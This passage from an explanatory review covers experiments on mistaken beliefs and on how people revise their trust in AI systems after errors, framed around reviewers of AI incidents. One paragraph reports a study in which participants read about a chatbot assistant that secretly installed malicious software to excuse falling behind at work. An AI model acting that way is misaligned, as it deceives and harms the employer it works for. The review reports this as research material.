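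The average participant chose the right model in 10 of the 14 rounds, where guessing would have given 7. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of participants could detect every kind of wrong model in the experiment, though even they seem to have chosen at random in more than a fifth of rounds. About a quarter could detect only some kinds, and the rest made no consistent use of the data.

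Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, did not help participants detect wrong models. An estimated 65% could detect every kind of wrong model at the lower stakes and 57% at the higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Lack of motivation therefore probably doesn't explain the mistakes.

Higher stakes seemed to change behavior in four extra rounds where both models were wrong. The estimated share of people who picked the model with fewer contradictions fell from 61% to 45%, while the share who picked the model with the better worst case rose from 9% to 22%.

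Picking the model with fewer contradictions could also lead to a worse investment. In one of these rounds, at the lower stakes, the best investment was about 78. The recommended investment was about 8 under the model with fewer contradictions and about 36 under the other, yet 61% of participants followed the first. A reviewer may likewise choose the account that best fits the records and end up with the worse remedy.

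A theory by Kfir Eliaz and Spiegler assumes that people adopt whichever model predicts the highest payoff for them. Ambuehl and Thysen also tested what people do when the models and charts are hidden and they cannot check anything. About a third of choices fitted the theory's assumption. The share fell below a tenth when they spelled out what each choice would pay if the other adviser turned out to be right. Most of these choices therefore seem to have come from misjudging the risks. A claim that a small patch will solve everything may appeal most to incident reviewers who cannot test it and do not ask what happens if it is wrong.

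### One account or several

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the Zurich experiment, people had to follow one adviser completely, so someone who thought the right model 70% likely would choose it every time and appear to have rejected the other. Charles and Kendall's slider would have let the same person move part of the way towards the wrong model. The Zurich experiment therefore cannot show how much people still believed the wrong models.

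The experiments also gave people different things to check. The facts in the chain story were all correct, so checking them against the table would have confirmed them. But the story falsely implied that BLUE leads to ON more often than GREEN does, and participants had to think of testing that themselves. Ambuehl and Thysen instead presented each model as an explicit graph beside a rival, and supplied charts that could contradict it.

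Differences in ability and pay probably explain less. The students in London were academically strong and still responded to the false stories, and tripling the stakes in Zurich did not make people more accurate. The setting may matter more. When Ambuehl and Thysen piloted their experiment online, over 80% of participants never opened a chart, so reviewers who are given the data may not look at it.

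Few people in either experiment relied on the most direct comparison. Only a quarter of the online participants first chose a frequency close to 50% in the Strong dataset, although counting the ON rows for each color would have led them there. In Zurich, people opened the chart that related the investment to the payoff in 26% of rounds. They preferred to test the steps in between, which worked well because it was clear what each model implied about those steps.

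The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most. They suggest that a reviewer who receives one account of a failure may check its facts, find them correct and give the account more weight than it deserves. Giving her a second account may only lead her to settle on a view between the two, unless the accounts disagree about something she can look up.

A company that blames the control room operators and a critic who blames the tool could agree on everything in the accident file. They would still disagree about whether operators are just as inattentive without the tool, so the reviewer also needs records of ordinary shifts.

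## Mistaken beliefs that survived feedback: a laboratory task and seaweed farmers

People can keep a mistaken belief even when their experience supplies all the evidence needed to correct it. A manager who has run the control room for years has seen many ordinary shifts, with the tool and without it, but she may still not have noticed that operators pay less attention when the tool is on.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

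Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave students in California a problem about 100 projects, 15 of them successes and 85 failures. A computer picked a project at random and tested it, and the test gave the right result 80% of the time. Participants had to say how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative.

On average, 12 of the 15 successes test positive, and so do 17 of the 85 failures. The chance of success is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, after a positive test and 4% after a negative one. More than half of the participants answered 80% and 20%, which would be right only if successes and failures were equally common. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Fewer than one in twenty got both answers right. The same arithmetic applies to an alarm for a rare fault in an AI system. Most of its alerts can be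 false even if it is right about most of the cases it checks.

Esponda and colleagues use "mental model" broadly, for any wrong understanding that makes people confident in a wrong answer. This includes base-rate neglect, which is not in itself a wrong arrow in a causal graph. Causal beliefs still seem to play a part in it. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which people neglected the base rate less when the problem said that benign cysts caused the false positives.

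Participants did the same task for 200 rounds. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project succeeded, and the screen listed all earlier rounds. By the end, they had seen about 59 positive tests on average. Their answers had no effect on what they saw, so their own choices could not keep them in a mistaken belief, as the dieter's do.

A second group did the same task without knowing how many projects were successes or how reliable the test was. These participants could learn only from outcomes. Further groups got extra help, and the correct answer in every case was 41%:

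| Group | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Knew the numbers | 54% |
| Learned from outcomes only | 46% |
| Knew the numbers and heard that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Knew the numbers and saw a running summary | 44% |
| Learned from outcomes only and saw a running summary | 41% |

The people who knew the numbers improved from a starting average of 64%, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first 100 rounds. They still ended up further from the truth than people who had started with less information. The gap came from those who had first answered 80% and 20%. The others who knew the numbers did about as well as the group that learned from outcomes only.

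The participants who neglected the base rate gave too much weight to each test result, and changed their judgments too little in response to 200 rounds of evidence that they were doing so.

### Confidence and attention

These participants were able to learn. In one version of the task, the computer told people after the first round that their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. Those who had started at 80% and 20% then gave final answers averaging 45% after a positive test, close to the 41% of the other participants in that version.

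In another version, participants could lock in their answers for all the remaining rounds, although this did not let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94% of those who did not know them. Stopping early is an imperfect sign of overconfidence, because someone who knows the numbers and uses them well needs less feedback, and the people who neglected the base rate stopped no earlier than the others who knew the numbers.

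The running summary left participants with little to work out for themselves. It showed, for example, the share of projects with positive tests that had succeeded so far. Even with this summary, 8% of those who knew the numbers gave the base-rate-neglect answers in both the first and last rounds.

Esponda and colleagues separate confidence from attention with a simple formula. A person treats her first answer as if it rested on η earlier observations, and takes in only a share σ of the n observations she then sees:

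belief = (η × first answer + σn × observed frequency) / (η + σn)

For positive tests, the estimated η was 4.2 and the estimated σ was 0.10 among people who knew the numbers. Among people who learned only from outcomes, the estimates were 2.2 for η and 0.18 for σ. So after 59 positive tests, people who knew the numbers behaved as if they had seen about six.

With these estimates, the formula gives final beliefs of about 51% and 44%, slightly below the actual averages. If the people who knew the numbers had kept the same confidence but been as attentive as the other group, their final belief would have been between 47% and 48%. Their lower attention therefore explains about half of the gap, and their higher confidence and higher starting point explain the rest.

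People also learned less about the reason for their mistake than about the right answer. Esponda and colleagues gave both main groups enough summarized feedback that almost everyone came close to the right answer of 41%. They then changed the problem so that 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% reliable, and everyone knew these numbers. Among people who had also known the numbers in the first problem, 25% ignored the base rate completely, compared with 47% of the other group. But after a negative test their average answer was 41%, when the right answer was 77%. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, likewise found that only half of the people who had learned a simpler rule from feedback still followed it when the numbers changed. An operator could learn that one system's alarms are usually false and still misread the alarms of the next system.

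The main result also held in a voting task. Participants voted for either a sure $6 or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing, and the gamble went ahead only if a computer also voted for it. The computer did so only when the gamble would pay $10, so a vote for the gamble could never earn less than $6. After about 100 rounds, 57% of the people who knew the amounts and the computer's rule from the start voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of those who were not told them at the start. When Esponda and colleagues described the options in a more complicated way, people were less sure of their first choice, and 70% of those with full information ended up voting for the gamble. An incident report that makes a failure look simple could therefore discourage readers from learning more.

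### A variable that farmers did not track

The project task took students 90 minutes, and they might have done better with more time or more at stake. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) describes seaweed farmers in Indonesia who had farmed it for an average of 18 years and made their living from it. They cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them five or six weeks later.

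In a survey of 489 farmers, nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how large their pods were. About as many would not guess the best size. Pods weighed 106 grams on average, and in plots where researchers sorted a farmer's pods by size, the large ones typically weighed 39 grams more than the small ones. Each farmer was therefore unintentionally testing different pod sizes every season without looking at the results.

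Hanna and colleagues ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For some farmers, they sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. They estimated that the typical farmer in this group could earn 7% more by always planting his best size instead of his average one, and 23% more than if he always planted his worst. For the rest, they tried a wider range of sizes and estimated a 38% gain from planting the best size instead of the farmer's average one. These gains are predictions based on past prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes.

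The trials also tested the distance between pods, which farmers did pay attention to. For 80% of farmers, the better of the two distances tested was 15 centimeters, which most of them already used. They had learned well from experience about the variable they watched, so they could probably do the calculations.

The farmers may have been misled by their earlier experience with other crops, where seed size often matters little and spacing matters a lot. Spacing is also still visible at harvest, but the original size of a pod is not. After an AI failure, the damage is likewise easy to see, but it may be impossible to find out how attentive the operator was beforehand.

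### What the trials and the summary changed

The farmers helped plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, and they could see all the figures. When Hanna and colleagues measured the farmers' pods again some time after the trials, they found no significant effect of taking part. They then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, with the best method highlighted, and talked him through it.

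About two months later, the trial farmers' pods had grown by about 7 grams relative to those of a control group. The share of these farmers who said they had changed a technique was about 16 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. In the control group, 11% reported a change.

The evidence for the summary's effect is moderate. The 7-gram increase was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it lost that significance once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between farmers. The change from the first follow-up to the second was clearer, with a p-value of 0.003, or 0.015 after the same adjustment. The average also understates the response, because some farmers learned they should plant smaller pods.

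Every farmer in the trials received the summary table, so we can't tell from the study what they would have done with more time and no table. They also knew that results were coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw figures. The table included a recommendation, and a recommendation may explain much of the effect in Charles and Kendall's experiment. For the farmers, the figures probably mattered too, since only about 10% had said they would change their methods on the advice of the government, a charity or a friend, while about 40% said they would do so because of results from other plots.

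### Why people miss the data that would correct them

*Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009) gives a theory of how such neglect lasts. In this theory, people notice a factor only if they already think it is likely to help them predict something. They cannot later recall what they did not notice, and they do not try to adjust for the missing information. Someone who wrongly believes a factor is irrelevant therefore never gathers the data that would change her mind. Hanna and colleagues use a version of this theory and prove that the losses can be far larger than the cost of attention.

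Overlooking the factor that matters can also lead people to blame an irrelevant one. In Schwartzstein's example, everyone is friendly during leisure and nobody is friendly at work, but a student meets professors mainly at work. If he does not notice the setting, he will remember 29% of his encounters with professors as friendly, compared with 62% of those with other people, and conclude that professors are unfriendly. The helpline reviewer makes the same kind of mistake when nobody records how hard the cases are.

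*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) describes mistakes that persist even when old data remain available, because people see no reason to look at the data. Suppose a patient feels certain that she recovers quickly from 30% of her colds without medicine, when the true figure is 50%. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and finds that 50% of them end quickly. She concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect. A company that feels certain how often its staff make mistakes may likewise check only its AI system's mistakes. It will then overrate or underrate the system, depending on whether it overestimates or underestimates the staff's mistakes.

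Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues value a fresh perspective partly because a newcomer who asks a different question can find the answer in old records that nobody has examined. This remedy works only if someone recorded the relevant facts and the records still exist.

They also warn that delegating work to other people or algorithms can make mistakes last longer. A manager who reads incident files herself may come across something she was not looking for. If she has an AI system answer only the questions she thinks are important, she may never find out that they were the wrong questions.

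Overly broad categories are hard to correct for a similar reason. If a reviewer files two different kinds of failure under one heading, they will collect no data that could show the difference. Unnecessary distinctions are easier to correct, because the reviewer collects data on each category and can discover that the failures are alike.

Checklists may help by making people pay attention to things they consider minor. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of eight hospitals in which the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. One common item is for team members to introduce themselves before the operation. The checklist may also have reminded surgeons of steps they already knew were important, so the fall in deaths is only weak evidence for the theory.

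### Events that the old model rules out

People sometimes discover a mistake they were not looking for. A man who believes in a false cure for baldness will eventually notice that he is still bald, but if he believes in a false cure for colds he may never notice anything wrong, because colds end anyway. In the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, people abandon a model when what they happen to notice is far more likely under an alternative.

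In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study what happens when a person observes an event that their beliefs ruled out. They use the story of a British governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected the number of cobras to fall, but people bred them for the money, some escaped, and the number rose. His model gave this outcome a probability of zero. Bayes's rule divides by the probability of what happened, so he could not use it to update his beliefs and had to adopt a different model.

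In this example the governor switches to the correct model only because Halpern and colleagues assume it is the one he would fall back on. A governor who blamed the increase on a wet summer would also have changed his mind, and might have raised the bounty.

They contrast him with a tribe whose members pray every morning because they believe the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day, as they expect. A single missed prayer would prove them wrong, but their belief gives them a strong reason never to miss one. Similarly, a company that has never run its AI system without a safeguard cannot tell from its own experience whether the safeguard works.

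When outcomes depend partly on chance, people can keep reacting to them without learning the truth. To adapt another example from Halpern and colleagues, suppose a company believes that one of two AI systems succeeds on 75% of jobs and the other on 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both succeed on 50%. The company starts with system A. Each success is 1.5 times as likely if A is the better system, but each failure is twice as likely if A is the worse one, so failures change the company's belief more than successes do. One success and one failure together shift the odds by 4 to 3 in favor of B, and ten of each shift them by about 18 to 1. The company switches to B, the evidence then starts to favor A, and the company keeps switching back and forth forever without learning that the two systems are equally good.

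### When a failure teaches

These theories suggest that a single failure is certain to expose a wrong model only if someone notices the failure and records what happened, including the details that the model treats as irrelevant, and those facts are impossible under the model. If the facts are merely unlikely, people who update by Bayes's rule may only move from one version of the wrong model to another.

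The farmers handled every pod but did not note its size, so they could not learn about the effect of size from a poor harvest. In the project task, the computer recorded everything and participants could look at the records. But a project can fail after a positive test whether its chance of success is 80% or 41%, so no single round could show that a participant's belief was wrong.

People are also unlikely to look for things they consider impossible. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that someone who pays attention only to what seems useful under her model may never notice an event the model rules out. The governor noticed because he cared about the number of cobras anyway. Companies have similar reasons to notice deaths and large losses, but not a gradual change in how closely operators watch a screen.

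Most AI failures will not be events that a reviewer's model rules out. The control-room reviewer expects inattentive operators to miss faults sometimes, so even a terrible accident fits her model. The difference in attention that would refute it can be seen only over many shifts.

She expects inattention on 25% of shifts, but the true rate with the tool is 40%. If she records 20 shifts with the tool and finds inattention on eight, the evidence favors the true rate over her expected rate by only about 3 to 1. If she finds it on 40 of 100 shifts, the evidence favors the true rate by more than 200 to 1. She can therefore correct her estimate from a long record of uneventful shifts, though not from one accident, if she thinks to count the shifts with inattention.

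The laboratory results suggest a way to get her to start counting. Participants learned much more from the same feedback after hearing that their first answer was wrong, even though nobody told them the right one. An outside investigator who can disprove a company's first explanation may therefore help even before finding a better one.

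## How people revise their beliefs about an AI system after it errs

Other researchers have shown people an AI system's mistakes and measured how much they revised their opinion of it, whereas the seaweed farmers and the students with 100 projects were not learning about AI. Some of these researchers found that people revise their opinion too little, and others found that people react more strongly than they would to a human's mistake.

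### Revisions of half the expected size

The most direct evidence of under-reaction comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 Americans three sets of ten tasks and an AI assistant to help. The tasks were finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar tasks, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

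In each of the 7,200 rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

How far a person should move depends on how firmly she held her starting belief. Before each set, participants therefore also said what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and expects to move to 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one. Bayes's rule gives exactly these figures for a person whose starting belief carries the weight of nine earlier answers. If the starting belief carries the weight of n₀ answers, the correct revision after answer number t is

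(outcome − Bayesian belief before that answer) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a wrong first answer, this is (0 − 0.60)/(9 + 1), a fall of six percentage points.

Biswas and colleagues then used a linear regression to relate people's actual revisions to the Bayesian ones. They subtracted each person's average revision within each set of tasks beforehand, so that a general drift up or down would not affect the result. A slope of 1 would mean that people revised by the full Bayesian amount. The slope was 0.52 (standard error 0.06).

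At that rate, the estimate of the person in the example would fall to about 57% after the first error instead of 54%. If the assistant got seven of the ten grammar tasks wrong, her estimate should end at 44% but would end at about 52%.

The main estimate uses fewer than half of the rounds, because many participants gave hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as expecting to trust the assistant less after a success. Looser rules for handling these answers gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

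Measurement error could still explain some of the shortfall. If people answer the hypothetical questions carelessly, the Bayesian revisions calculated from their answers will contain random errors, which pull the slope towards zero. But the benchmark is also undemanding, because for the first answer in each set it is the revision that participants had predicted for themselves.

Biswas and colleagues report a single slope of 0.52 for right and wrong answers together, which could come from people who respond fully to successes and almost ignore failures, or who do the reverse. The experiment is good evidence that people learn slowly about an AI system, but not that they are reluctant to think worse of it. Someone who learns slowly from successes will stay too suspicious of a good system.

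Slow learning also affected behavior, since participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was more accurate. According to the fitted relationship, a three-point drop in believed accuracy lowers the odds of delegating by about 5%, and a six-point drop lowers them by about 10%.

The result is a little surprising, because one right or wrong answer is weak evidence about a system's accuracy, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people over-react to weak evidence. But participants in that study started from even odds on a simple question, whereas the participants here were estimating a rate, and their own answers determined how far they should have revised it. The strength of the evidence alone does not seem enough to predict whether people will over-react or under-react.

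### Opinions that carry over to the next task

When one participant's belief was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one set of tasks, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is harsh, since the same assistant handled all three sets and it can be reasonable to expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at another.

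The carry-over might also show only that some people are optimistic about AI throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the carry-over shrank from 3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. But this check is biased against finding carry-over, because each person moved to a new set only twice. Someone who happens to give a high answer at the start of the second set will probably also end that set high, then start the third set lower than she started the second. Her high ending belief is then followed by a lower start, which hides any carry-over.

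The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that beliefs carry over from one set of tasks to the next, though the effect is small. Participants who had just seen the assistant get 90% of picture questions right began their next set with estimates about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it get 30% of grammar tasks right. Because the order was random, differences in optimism can't explain the gap.

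### Algorithm aversion and what came after it

The best-known claim of over-reaction dates from 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Later work found the opposite in some settings, a preference for algorithmic advice that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore named algorithm appreciation. This preference tends to appear when people see the algorithm as competent or the task as objective.

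These findings mostly concern whose advice people choose to take, which does not reveal what they believe about the advisers. Someone may think an algorithm is more accurate and still prefer a human adviser, perhaps because they can ask a person questions.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, measured expectations more directly. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and asked after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They told some participants that the sequences came from an AI model's stock-market predictions, others that they came from a human forecaster's predictions, and others that they came from dice.

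Each sequence had a mirror image, with successes and failures swapped. For example, the mirror image of four successes followed by failure, success, failure, success was four failures followed by success, failure, success, failure. The difference between people's answers to the two sequences measures how much they reacted to the record. They reacted most when the record belonged to a human, less when it belonged to an AI, and least when it belonged to dice. A poor record therefore lowered their expectations less for an AI than for a human, which is the reverse of algorithm aversion.

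Stock prices are hard to predict, so eight results may be very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If so, the people who reacted strongly to the human's record made the bigger mistake. The finding therefore does not prove that people under-reacted to the AI.

Other patterns were similar for AI and human sources. After a long streak, people expected dice to change direction much more than they expected an AI or a human to. The effect of good or bad news about people's own results so far also did not clearly differ between those who had followed the AI and those who had followed the human.

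### From one AI's error to all AIs

Even if people are no harder on the AI system that failed, they may think worse of other AI systems. In four experiments in different settings, Dai, Wang and colleagues (*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, 2026) found that people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they regard AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Earlier, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found the same pattern with government welfare programs, in 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants.

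*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing. Some participants read about a chatbot or human assistant who installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant who installed ordinary software. In the first study, with 720 people, the misconduct lowered people's opinion of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

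In the second study, the assistant had a name, and 684 participants gave their opinions of all AIs and all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humanity. They judged the individual assistant less harshly, though, when it was an AI.

None of these experiments shows that people over-react by the standard of Bayes's rule, because they compare reactions to AI with reactions to humans, not with how much generalization the evidence justified. Some generalization from one AI to others is sensible because many products run on the same few models, so a fault in one may well exist in another. Human assistants don't share software in this way. The belief that an AI will repeat its error is also partly right, since a deployed model usually keeps a fault until its developer changes something.

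A reviewer needs to know which systems share the part that failed. A hospital that stops using every AI product because one scheduling chatbot invented an appointment has probably reacted too broadly. Only replacing the chatbot with a rival product built on the same model may be too narrow a response.

### Errors that a person would not make

People may also misjudge an AI system because they expect it to fail where a person would. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this human projection.

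Their theory starts from a sensible way of judging people. In a hypothetical class, half of the students are strong and half are weak. Strong students fail 5% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while weak students fail 20% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones. A student who fails an easy problem is therefore 80% likely to be weak, compared with 70% for a student who fails a hard one. But if how hard people find a problem has nothing to do with an AI's results, its failures on easy and hard problems deserve the same reaction. Someone who judges the AI like a student will react too strongly to its failures on easy problems, too weakly to its failures on hard ones, or both.

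Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model since far surpassed, solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how many people failed it.

In the experiment, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen human. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' first estimates were about 6.5 points lower for the human and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for the human, though they should not have relied on it at all for ChatGPT. As the theory predicts, they lowered their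 estimates more after ChatGPT failed a problem that people find easy, and raised them more after it solved one that people find hard.

Another 117 people had a chance to learn from experience. They made 60 decisions about whether a human or the AI should solve a problem, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colors:

| Problems | Human success rate | AI success rate |
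|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants assigned ten blue and ten green problems to humans or the AI. The best choice was to give the blue ones to humans and the green ones to the AI, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving everything to humans 10.1.

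Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on the best mix. When she sees the AI beat humans on green problems, she concludes that it is more able in general and must beat them on blue problems too. Giving the AI every problem is then a personal equilibrium, like the dieter's use of her supplement.

Most participants did not give the AI every problem, but how Dreyfuss and Raux presented it affected their choices. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% chose the best mix. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best mix. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Dreyfuss and Raux also picked success rates that made overuse of the AI especially likely.

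Spiegler's result that extra arrows do not bias beliefs does not apply here, because a person who projects assumes in advance that the arrow from human difficulty to AI failure is strong, rather than estimating its strength from the data.

The same assumption can make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired answers that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might be told where to install one, or which brand of baby food is best.

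Parents' beliefs about Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it (about 6 and 15 people), so the evidence on actual use is weak.

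Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who rejected it may have missed out on good answers. However, they had seen only its failures, and even someone who reasoned well might have expected more failures. The experiment shows that the strangeness of an error affects how people react, but not which of the two groups had more accurate beliefs.

### A test with more errors to look at

A later experiment did not clearly find that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones.

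Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it, so it was in their interest to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that task difficulty matters as much as two extra errors. However, on a survey question about how well they expected AI to perform, participants marked the tool down more for errors on simple diagrams.

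Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may mind strange errors less if the pattern of errors is easy to learn. Their participants saw ten attempts and then a summary, whereas the people who revised their estimates of ChatGPT had seen one result.

The bids also show roughly whether people reacted enough to the errors. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half of the time is worth 25 cents. If people had judged the tool only by its ten attempts, they should have bid 20 cents less after five errors than after one, but they bid only 6 cents less. A 6-cent difference would be right only for people whose earlier beliefs counted as much as about 23 attempts.

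Most of the shortfall came from people who had seen a good record. They bid 27 cents for something that appeared to be worth 45, while those who had seen five errors bid 21 cents for something that appeared to be worth 25. Part of the shortfall may reflect caution about losing money, or people's doubt about their own ability to write instructions for the tool. Still, people who react too little to an AI system's record are not necessarily too lenient with it.

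### Two questions about the same failure

Fan and colleagues found that the question people are asked also affects how strongly they react. In their main experiment, 279 participants saw one month's stock-price growth for an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, with a lot of random variation. Participants estimated the probability that the firm was good and, separately, its expected growth in the next month.

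The two answers should have been the same number. If a firm is 70% likely to be good, its expected growth is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But people moved much further from their starting point when they forecast growth:

| Version of the experiment | Average revision about the firm | Average revision about the next outcome | Correct revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth could take many values | 14.3 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
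| Price simply went up or down | 11.0 | 14.2 | 18.7 |

(The second row puts the forecasts on the same scale as the beliefs about the firm.)

The gap came largely from people taking shortcuts. When they judged the firm, 30% of their answers repeated the starting odds. When they forecast growth, 20% of their answers were 100 or 0, as if they were certain which kind of firm it was, and another 12% repeated the growth they had just seen. Showing people their own judgments of the firm while they made their forecasts did little to narrow the gap.

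Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be sound, failing on 5% of jobs, or faulty, failing on 45%. After one failure, the system is 90% likely to be faulty, and its chance of failing on the next job is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 5% = 41%. A reviewer might put the chance of a fault at only 70% but forecast a 45% chance of another failure, because that is how often faulty systems fail. She has under-reacted to the failure in judging whether the system is faulty and over-reacted in predicting the next job. Her two estimates are also inconsistent, since a 70% chance of a fault implies a 33% chance of another failure.

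Over-reaction in forecasts is a less reliable finding than the gap between the two questions. In the version where prices only went up or down, people revised their answers too little on average for both questions, though somewhat more when forecasting. In the main version, the average over-reaction in forecasts disappeared once Fan and colleagues excluded answers that were impossible or moved in the wrong direction.

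This fits the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which participants made a forecast after seeing results that were simply right or wrong, and under-reacted to them. If the gap carries over to AI systems, these participants would have revised their beliefs even less had they been asked whether the assistant was defective.

Fan and colleagues found that people used the shortcuts that produce over-reaction less often when asked about growth in an earlier month than when asked about a later one. Two reviewers with the same incident file could therefore disagree because one is estimating how often the system failed last year and the other how often it will fail next year.

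### When nobody points out the error

Participants in the AI experiments above usually learned for certain that the AI had made a mistake, but someone who oversees an AI system often has only her own judgment to check its output against.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied what happens when the two conflict. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reached its advice.) They showed 377 Americans up to 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answers.

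On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They hardly moved when it confirmed a judgment they were confident in, and they moved furthest when it contradicted one.

Kovach and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs less when they started in the middle of the scale than when they started at the end that the AI contradicted. This was also true of participants who had received figures on the AI's accuracy. Bayes's rule predicts the opposite if the AI has a fixed, known reliability. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, and it announces "under 21". Someone who was 50% sure that the person was over 21 should drop to 20%, while someone who was 95% sure should drop only to 83%.

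An overseer is most likely to catch an error when she feels sure that the AI is wrong, and these results suggest that this is also when its output changes her judgment most. If her confidence drops from 95% to 75%, she still disagrees with the AI. But she may be less inclined to record the disagreement as a failure, and an unrecorded failure can't change anyone's opinion of the system.

How often people check an AI system's answers is as important as how they revise their beliefs about it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) simulates a population of users who learn a system's true quality only by checking its answers, and otherwise form a less precise and more favorable impression. When simulated users could see others accepting answers unchecked and tended to copy them, a measure of harmful unchecked use rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulation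 uses no human data and this result depends largely on its assumptions, but it describes how people could under-react to a system's errors even if everyone responds sensibly to the errors they see.

### Being right about accuracy and wrong about harm

Most of these studies measured people's beliefs about how often an AI system is right. A person can estimate this accurately and still base a deployment choice on a badly wrong causal model.

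The reviewer in the second version of the control room could have updated her beliefs perfectly after every alarm and every miss. More data on the tool's accuracy would not have corrected her mistake, which was to overlook the tool's effect on the operators' attention.

Conversely, a reviewer who knows that the tool affects attention, but adjusts her estimate only half as much as each month's figures warrant, will underestimate the effect at first. More months of data should bring her estimate closer to the truth.

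Human projection falls between these cases. It is more than slow learning because it is a mistaken belief about what causes an AI system to fail, but it concerns which tasks the system will get wrong, not how those errors affect people.

The remedies differ as well. Biswas and colleagues suggest that an AI product could display its recent record, such as eight verified answers out of ten. This might help people who learn too slowly, and perhaps those who read too much into one strange mistake, but it would not correct the control-room reviewer's causal model.

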